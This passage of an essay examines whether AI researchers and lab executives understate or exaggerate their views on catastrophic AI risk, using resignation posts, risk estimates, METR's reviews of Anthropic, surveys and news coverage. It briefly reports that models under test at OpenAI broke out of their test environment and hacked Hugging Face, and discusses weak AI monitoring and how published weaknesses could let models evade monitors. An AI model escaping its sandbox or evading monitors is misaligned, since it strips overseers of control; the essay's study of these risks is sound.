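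Commercial motives can't explain why people without a product to sell are worried. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio is a university professor. Critics suggest that such people are motivated instead by attention, funding or the approval of friends.

Attention is the pressure whose direction is hardest to determine, but it probably rewards confidence more than alarm. A journalist is more likely to call someone who predicts the end of humanity than someone who says the question is difficult, though a famous scientist who calls the whole idea nonsense gets calls too.

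Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and government agencies. Critics told Politico that this network steered lawmakers towards speculative dangers and away from present ones. If the foundation chose people who were already worried, it made alarm more visible in Washington without anyone misstating a belief.

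The most direct evidence of pressure within these communities comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that a small group with unusual values had too much influence over research on existential risk. Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, partly because of disagreements about whether to publish it and whether funders would then refuse to support them or their institutions. This is one side's account, and the two did publish. They were also criticising the field's methods, not claiming that AI was safe, but a junior researcher who had come to doubt that AI was dangerous could reasonably expect at least as much trouble.

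### One expert, several audiences

The same expert can face opposite pressures in a single week. The earlier formula for a compromise between honesty and reputation could explain how. Suppose an expert privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. A senator would most respect an answer of 5 percent, and the expert cares twice as much about the senator's opinion as about being honest. An investor who takes danger as a sign of power would be most impressed by 40 percent, and the expert cares as much about impressing the investor as about being honest. With a friend, the expert has no reputation to protect.

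| Who is listening | Most welcome answer | Weight of reputation | What the expert says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | None | 0 | 20% |
| A senator | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| An investor | 40% | 1 | 30% |
| The senator and the investor together | 5% and 40% | 2 and 1 | 17.5% |

These numbers are invented, and real audiences vary. An investor in a company that sells AI to hospitals may want to hear that the technology is harmless, and an expert may find it hard to speak plainly to a friend who works at a safety institute. An expert who says 10 percent on Tuesday and 30 percent on Thursday has not necessarily changed their mind, and may not belong to either camp. A reader who finds only one of these statements will misjudge which way the expert leans.

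When both audiences hear the same answer, the expert says 17.5 percent, which is closer to the truth than what either hears alone. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons described a related effect in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Someone who would mislead each of two listeners in private may be credible in front of both, because a lie that pleases one would displease the other. But if both audiences want the same distortion, speaking to them together makes it worse, and if they want different answers, the expert can also avoid saying anything definite.

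Sam Altman's statements show how hard it is to tell whether someone is misstating their views. In 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the line, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. He said that AI could do significant harm to the world only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Two weeks later, Altman signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He may have chosen milder words for the senators or just followed Blumenthal's lead.

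## How far do experts' public statements on AI risk depart from what they believe?

The virologists' Slack messages let outsiders compare what particular scientists wrote in private with what they published. Few such records exist for AI. One is a May 2015 email, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. This fits the fear of superhuman AI that Altman expressed on his blog that year. But Musk was already warning about AI and Altman wanted his support, so Altman had a reason to please him even in a private email.

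Most of the other evidence comes from insiders' accounts of their colleagues, outside reviewers' observations at one company, and researchers' answers to surveys.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers would "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

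This is a second-hand accusation of knowledge falsification through hedging. Coxon named nobody and did not compare anyone's public statements with their private ones.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he judged the two companies differently. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked into a race, whereas OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right about OpenAI, many people there sound calm about AI risk because they aren't very worried about it.

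Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

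Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely he thought literal extinction was, but that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that he and his colleagues were frightened and that this was not a marketing trick.

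The replies are good evidence of what these six people believe but weaker evidence about everyone else, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to join in and people tend to confide their fears to those who share them. The replies are also better evidence that people inside the companies are afraid than that they soften their views in public, since none identified an executive who had told a journalist one thing and a colleague another. Axios provides the nearest thing to independent support. Its reporters had talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned", but Axios did not compare those conversations with what the same people said on the record.

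Coxon gave up his equity by leaving, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes him more credible than Thomas, who said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a slightly better chance of survival but had not had to do it. Giving up the money is evidence that Coxon meant what he said about his own fear, but weaker evidence that he judged his colleagues correctly.

That autumn, several researchers gave numerical estimates of the risk they feared from AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects some of them. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports another, from video testimonies gathered by the nonprofit Palisade Research. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) gives Turner's estimate.

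| Researcher | Employer | Chance of extinction | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | One in three | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

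Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums. "More than 10 percent" is true whether an expert privately thinks 11 percent or 60, so it would be convenient for someone who wanted to be honest without sounding wild. It is also natural for someone who has no precise number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

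Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed. Anthropic also planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. Both companies launched new models that same month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Irving criticized their version of slowing down as "don't speed up a lot".

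According to Marks, people might keep building the technology even if they are afraid of it, because each company faces commercial pressure and fears that less responsible competitors will get ahead.

### What insiders had already said

Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already made Coxon's point in one form or another. This considerably weakens the charge of concealment.

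Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed it. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further, writing that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

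Some had spoken even earlier. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Two months later, Hubinger described alignment as a hard, unsolved problem in the title of a post. Before Coxon resigned, anyone who followed the subject closely could have learned that senior people at these companies feared a catastrophe.

The remaining part of Coxon's charge concerns wording. "Really, really badly" is gentler than "kill us all", and the July statement does not mention death or extinction. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". Coxon described this kind of softening. But Amodei may have chosen broad words because he had several disasters in mind, including some that people would survive, and the July statement had to be acceptable to the least alarmed of its more than a thousand signatories.

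Zeteo asked the researchers who replied to Coxon why they had taken so long to speak up. One answer is that speaking openly became less risky once he had gone first. Another is that the evidence had changed. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Nolan reports that such incidents alarmed many researchers in the labs. Experts who became more afraid in July and spoke up in September were not hiding that fear in June. The replies don't show when their writers' fears began, so both answers may be right for different people.

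### What reviewers saw inside Anthropic

A company's published risk assessments are also public statements, and are more deliberate than a post on X. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared some of Anthropic's assessments with evidence from inside the company.

In October 2026, METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples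 that do not appear in the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR said elsewhere that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

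METR did not accuse Anthropic of insincerity, and its findings can be explained without it. Anthropic may have misjudged the acceleration when it wrote the August report. It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research while that research is under way, and METR was looking at October, when more evidence was available. If so, Anthropic's private belief was wrong in the same way as its public statement.

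Redaction, by contrast, leaves readers worse informed even if every sentence in the report is sincere. A company that wants to look safe would remove mainly worrying details, while one that removes only what would help competitors should remove reassuring ones too. The missing examples made Anthropic's monitoring look stronger than METR thought it was, which fits a wish to look safe. But there is also a safety reason to withhold a monitoring system's weak points, since publishing them would show people, and perhaps future models, how to evade it.

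Anthropic's decision to let METR see the evidence also counts against a plan to deceive, since a company trying to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to invite outsiders to measure it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic therefore took the acceleration seriously without endorsing METR's view of how far the acceleration had already gone.

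Hubinger explained that his estimate doesn't contradict his employer's low-risk finding. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The estimate and the finding can both be sincere, but someone who read only the finding would come away much less worried than someone who read only Hubinger's post.

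### What researchers tell surveys

Surveys report answers anonymously, which removes some of the pressures on named speakers. The best known come from the research group AI Impacts. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal responded, about 15 percent of those contacted. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces one question, which asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5 percent.

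The wording affects the answers. Nolan reports that in the group's 2022 survey, the median was also 5 percent for that outcome in general, but 10 percent when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI. The more specific question should not produce a higher estimate, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different random groups of researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Perhaps the more specific question made the disaster easier to picture. Since a change of wording can double the median, it can't be used to detect a small gap between private and public views.

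Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported that some researchers suggested funding from supporters of campaigns on existential risk may have influenced the survey's framing. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate its robustness. The organisers had tried to reveal little about the subject before people agreed to take part, which should have reduced any overrepresentation of researchers with strong views about extinction.

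*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, asked a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3 percent finished it. Of those who answered the question, 3.4 percent named existential risk. More mentioned malicious use, misinformation or jobs, and 5.1 percent mentioned hype.

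O'Donovan and colleagues see this finding as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. They are right, but the 3 percent figure is easy to misread. It covers only existential risk, because they separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified safety problems (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 percent, depending on how many people mentioned more than one. Someone could also put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

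Survey results also depend heavily on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 experts, about 10 percent of those its author emailed. Of the respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A journalist could accurately quote this survey to show that experts are alarmed, or the London one to show that they aren't.

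| Survey | When people answered | Sample and response | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers, about 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers, 7.6% | The one thing that most worries you | 3.4% name existential risk |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Published in 2025 | 111 experts, about 10% | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agree |
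| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | February 2026 | 59 people at a summit | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

Low response rates could distort any of these results. Suppose that 20 percent of all researchers were very worried, and that they were twice as likely as the rest to answer. They would then make up 33 percent of the responses. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because they had given up on surveys, they would make up 11 percent.

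The 59 safety leaders are a different population, and their median does not represent the view of the field. They came to a summit on existential risk, and the results cover only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. One reader commented on the survey to complain of an echo chamber, in which organisers choose people partly for agreeing with a set of ideas, give them essays that argue for those ideas and then poll them.

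*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These estimates should not be compared directly with a median of 5 percent for extinction, because the study's examples of catastrophe, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, are far less severe than extinction.

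Coxon was talking about executives and senior researchers at a few companies, and a larger limitation of the surveys in the table is that none reports separately on the senior staff of leading labs. In the London survey, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The surveys can show that researchers in general are less alarmed than Hubinger, but not whether his colleagues are.

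Experts' stated views also go out of date quickly. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35 percent of researchers wanted AI development to go more slowly and a similar share wanted it to go faster, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers*. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The surveys drew on different people, so the increase may not be exact. Still, after the events of summer 2026, a calm answer from 2024 is a poor guide to what the same person privately thinks now.

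*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 language models, when asked the AI Impacts question, gave an estimate of about 10 percent, double the human median. Language models learn largely from published text, so if that text badly understated what experts believe, one might expect the models' estimates to fall below the experts' private ones. The higher estimate is only a weak hint that published text does not badly understate experts' beliefs, because companies also train their models in how to discuss such subjects, and the models have probably learned from reports of these surveys.

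### How researchers misjudge one another

Even people inside a field can be wrong about what their colleagues think. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey measured this for natural language processing, the branch of AI that works on human language. In it, 480 researchers said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, then estimated what share of the others would agree.

One statement was that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents expected 47 percent to agree, but only 17 percent did. They also underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic theory and work with other disciplines. A researcher who doubted scaling would have felt outnumbered despite belonging to a large majority, and might well have kept quiet.

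This mistake could have arisen without anyone lying. A few successful labs talked about scaling a great deal, and people may have assumed that the view they heard most often was the most common one. In the same survey, 36 percent of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That was before ChatGPT, when a student who judged the field by its public statements could easily have supposed that hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

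The metasurvey is too old to describe opinion today, but the error it found is relevant to Coxon's testimony. Language researchers who saw their colleagues every day, as Coxon did, were still wrong by 30 percentage points about how common a view was. But Coxon also claimed to have heard particular people say they were afraid, which is harder to get wrong.

### The figure of 82 percent

It would be a mistake to use the much-quoted figure of 82% as the suppression rate in the earlier calculations, even though it seems to measure suppression directly. The figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a communications firm, which *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported under the headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety."

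The question was whether people had ever stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. An engineer who once said nothing about a manager's inflated sales claim, or about a chatbot that got dates wrong, would count. Only safety appears in the headline. Staying quiet in a meeting also differs from misleading the public, and someone who held back once may have spoken up twenty other times. Most people in most jobs have probably kept a professional doubt to themselves at some point.

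The survey also has a selection problem, because people who have something to say about keeping quiet are more likely to answer it. A communications firm also gains publicity from a striking result. Those who had kept quiet gave plausible enough reasons, with 42 percent citing fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent citing fear of losing equity. But nearly a quarter of the workers also said their company overstated what its AI could do, so even taken at face value, the survey describes pressure to exaggerate as well as to keep quiet.

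### Three readings of the record

If experts mostly understate the danger, they should give higher estimates once they leave their employers. The numbers from autumn 2026 fit this loosely. Turner and Irving, who had left DeepMind, put the risk at one in three and about 50 percent respectively, while Hubinger and Nanda, who still worked at leading labs, said only that it was at least about 10 percent. But Williams gave the highest figure while working at OpenAI, though for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The most frightened people also have the most reason to leave, so former employees would sound more alarmed even if everyone were candid.

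If this reading is right, researchers should also seem more worried in surveys than in public debate. That now looks false for the field as a whole, since the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the risk well below the figures Amodei and Hubinger have given publicly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by a university researcher, suggests that academics may hold back for a different reason. Their predecessors promised too much before the "AI winters", periods when the field fell into disrepute, and academics have been wary of speculation ever since. Their caution resembles that of climate scientists, and a researcher who dislikes speculating may not have a private estimate to hide.

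Experts, especially at AI companies, may instead exaggerate the danger for gain. If so, insiders should be calmer in private than in public, and some should admit this once they no longer have shares to protect. Coxon gave up his shares and said the opposite. The insiders who talked with Axios' reporters over several months sounded increasingly worried, though they too knew they were talking to journalists. Anthropic also said in a published report that the present risk from its products was low, which a company trying to sell them by frightening people would have little reason to do.

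This reading fits claims about what AI can do better. In the London survey, 7 percent of researchers at companies named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of other researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting study, found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But this gap doesn't show that the warnings were insincere, or even wrong. The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

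The remaining possibility is that experts mostly say what they believe and disagree with each other. If so, they should disagree about as much in surveys as they do in public, and their differences should follow from what they know and what they work on. Both are broadly true. In the forecasting study, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. In the London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 percent compared with 1 percent). People who see the most advanced models before release have evidence that academics lack, which could explain why lab staff sound more alarmed even if everyone is saying what they believe.

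Coxon only claimed to have witnessed one thing, that the same people spoke differently in two settings, and sincere disagreement cannot explain that. If his account is accurate, some senior people at leading labs express less fear to the press than they feel. Nobody has shown how many do this or how large the difference is, but it is probably more in tone than in numbers, since several of them have publicly named double-digit risks. Readers therefore have some reason to suspect that a lab executive who says AI "could go badly" has a darker private view, but on present evidence they should mostly believe a university researcher who says that misinformation is the bigger worry.

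## What do students and journalists take from the record?

Few people read experts' statements on AI risk firsthand. Students tend to hear about them from a lecturer, a supervisor or a friend in the field, and most other people hear about them from the news. These go-betweens can unknowingly repeat an expert's misstatement, and they can also distort a sincere statement.

| Step | How a false impression can arise | What could correct it |
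|---|---|---|
| An expert speaks in public | The expert shades a private belief | Colleagues who disagree openly |
| A supervisor decides what to discuss | Silence looks like lack of concern | A private conversation |
| A newcomer repeats an estimate | One opinion looks like many | Asking where the number came from |
| A reporter chooses whom to call | A few voices stand in for the field | A survey, or sources with no stake |
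| A reporter writes the story | The story changes what the expert said | The expert's own words |

### Courses and supervisors

AI textbooks differ in how much they cover catastrophic risk. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard introduction by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses the danger of machines that pursue the wrong objective, and Russell is well known for warning about it. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, is almost entirely about methods. A student reading it today would not guess that Bengio fears a catastrophe. But Bengio wasn't hiding anything in 2016. He has said that ChatGPT's arrival changed his mind about how urgent the danger was.

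Many researchers seem to have finished their training without encountering the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many of its respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the three-cohort example, concern fades similarly, as fewer students look into the question. But a lecturer may leave the subject out for lack of time rather than for fear of what colleagues would think.

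In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than others to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also expected AI to overtake humans sooner, and their forecasts roughly matched those of AI experts. This is evidence against the idea that such classes mainly teach students to find AI risk embarrassing. But students who already take AI seriously may be the ones who choose the classes, and the survey didn't compare students' views before and after taking them.

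About 40 percent of the 273 undergraduates agreed with the statement on extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters had agreed with the same wording in July 2023. The two groups differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that a university education makes people less worried, but the students were clearly not more alarmed than the public.

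Neither survey asked students what their supervisors had told them, so we can only guess how students interpret a supervisor's silence. They could easily treat it as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried supervisor brings up catastrophe with one student in five and an unworried one never does. Silence is then 80 percent likely from a worried supervisor and certain from an unworried one. A student who started at even odds should lower the probability that the supervisor is worried only from 50 to 44 percent.

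Alarm can be almost as uninformative. If 90 percent of worried supervisors at a safety institute and 60 percent of unworried ones talk as if time is running out, a student who was 50 percent sure that a supervisor was worried should be only 60 percent sure after hearing such talk. In either place, the student would learn more by asking the supervisor privately.

### How one estimate becomes a dozen

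People who join the field of AI safety hear many estimates and often can't tell where they came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* is a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long funded work on AI risk. It argues that few of the people who quote a date for the arrival of advanced AI have worked one out themselves. If so, people may be treating one another's views as independent when they all come from the same ten or so forecasters. The post adds that the same is probably true of P(doom).

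As an example, a commenter on the post said they had heard from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would very soon reach a certain milestone. Those people's reason was that a lot of smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people and found that the claim had come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later. Trusting a well-placed expert can be a good way to form a belief, but the dozen people were passing on one man's claim. If he had been exaggerating, they would have repeated the exaggeration in good faith. The commenter was also recalling the story years later and had forgotten what the milestone was.

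Copying doesn't have to be complete to do damage. Suppose *n* people make estimates with errors of similar size, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 7. With a correlation of 0.5 it comes to 1.9, and even a million people would be worth only 2. A newcomer who hears twenty people say "around 2040" is likely to feel much surer than this justifies.

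Averaging estimates also doesn't remove a distortion that everyone has copied. If a prominent researcher publicly gives half their private estimate of the risk and nineteen others adopt that figure, the average of the twenty public estimates is half of what the researcher believes.

In October 2022, 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk said whose views they relied on most for the timing of advanced AI. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions.

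This partly supports the post's suspicion, but many respondents claimed to have thought the question through. They may have exaggerated, because having your own view is impressive on these forums. The people who chose to answer were probably not typical users either. One reader of the results admitted that even the opinions they thought of as their own owed a good deal to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

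Deference is hard to notice when the speaker also gives reasons. Another commenter on the post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is *N* years away because of these technical facts" may accept the facts mainly out of trust in the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments or never heard them. Such a belief feels hard in Kuran's sense but is still largely soft. A third commenter said that people in AI safety do the reverse with critics such as Gary Marcus, dismissing them because they are outsiders and perhaps even becoming surer of their own view when a critic attacks it.

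A community that worries about AI does not always reward the highest risk estimates, though newcomers might expect it to. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a participant in an August 2020 survey of researchers recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65 percent when they expected reputable colleagues to say 10. They gave their real figure anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. Under their own name, they might have been tempted to give a lower one, and anyone who copied them would have started from that lower number.

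### Whom reporters quote

Journalists also rely on a small number of experts. Academics make up only about 17 percent of the sources in news articles on AI. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a factsheet from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, counted news mentions of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. In each country, ten scholars received more than 70 percent of the mentions. Across both countries, the 16 percent of scholars with industry affiliations received almost 65 percent.

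Journalists also often quote company staff and executives. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of 2018 coverage in six British outlets and found that industry supplied more sources than any other group. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67 percent of the people quoted on AI in the *New York Times* between January and March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The "experts" the newspaper cited on what a technology could do were typically industry insiders, and it tended to present outside experts as sceptics or contrarians.

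A reporter who wants to know what an unreleased model can do has good reason to call the company that built it. But the company's staff also have shares, contracts and loyalties that could lead them to misstate a risk. If the same few people supply most of the quotations, a distortion they share will reach most readers, and the hundreds of academics who might have contradicted them won't be in the story.

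Articles that rely on industry sources are not necessarily flattering. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found a generally cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors talked about their own tools, so a second source may well act as a check. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar study, which found that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 were more critical than people had assumed.

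The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) is harsher, concluding that reporters often take the industry's claims at face value. Researchers may disagree partly because they study different outlets. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that most studies cover only American or British news, and that the public tends to read free websites rather than paywalled quality newspapers.

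Readers in different countries also hear about different dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that the mix of risks varied considerably, although socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most attention overall. None of these studies compared what the quoted experts said with what they privately believed, so the studies can show whose distortions would reach the public, but not whether there were any.

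Chatbots may narrow the selection further. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from AI search tools made by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. About 9 percent of the citations were to news sources, and most of those were to a small number of outlets. Users were no less satisfied when the news sources were of lower quality. Yang didn't look specifically at questions about AI risk, but someone who asks such a tool what experts fear could get an answer based on the same few newspapers.

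### One expert on each side

A reporter who can't judge a dispute often quotes one expert from each side. On AI catastrophe, these might be Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Neither expert has misstated anything, but a reader who averages their estimates gets about 50 percent, ten times the median researcher's answer of 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey. The survey's mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers.

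If a reporter always quotes one expert who is alarmed about AI risk and one who isn't, the story will show the same split whether 5, 50 or 95 percent of the field is alarmed. Readers therefore learn nothing from it about how expert opinion is distributed. The format also leaves out people with moderate views, who, as Loury argued, may already speak up less than others.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers and found that about 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations. Scientists largely agreed by then that humans were contributing, so these articles made a near-consensus look like an even split. AI researchers have no such consensus for journalists to obscure. A debate between two of them also lets a novice hear how each answers the other's objections, which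 Goldman considered useful evidence.

A reporter can do better by adding evidence that readers can check. For a September segment, NPR (2025) offered a reading list that began with two essays from *The Atlantic*, an argument that advanced AI would kill everyone and a rebuttal. The list also included research on deception by AI systems and METR's research on whether AI was speeding up AI development. A listener who read that research would depend less on which essayist sounded more sincere.

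### The coverage of September 2026

In March 2026, McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy complained in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The complaint introduced an interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the centre had a reason to stress how neglected the subject was. Less than six months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put the subject on the evening news. His main post had 24 million views within two days, and Evan Hubinger's reply had 40 million.

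Someone who judged experts' concern by the amount of coverage would have thought the experts lost interest by March and panicked in September. Some did become more afraid over the summer, but others had voiced their fears well before. The Fox News column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) argued that the "sheer volume of coverage" had created a sense of crisis, and that the journalists responsible had little idea how serious the threat was.

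Zeteo asked why the insiders had taken so long to speak up and listed warnings from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Most were reacting to the same post, but a reader could easily mistake them for nine independent witnesses or a sample of the industry.

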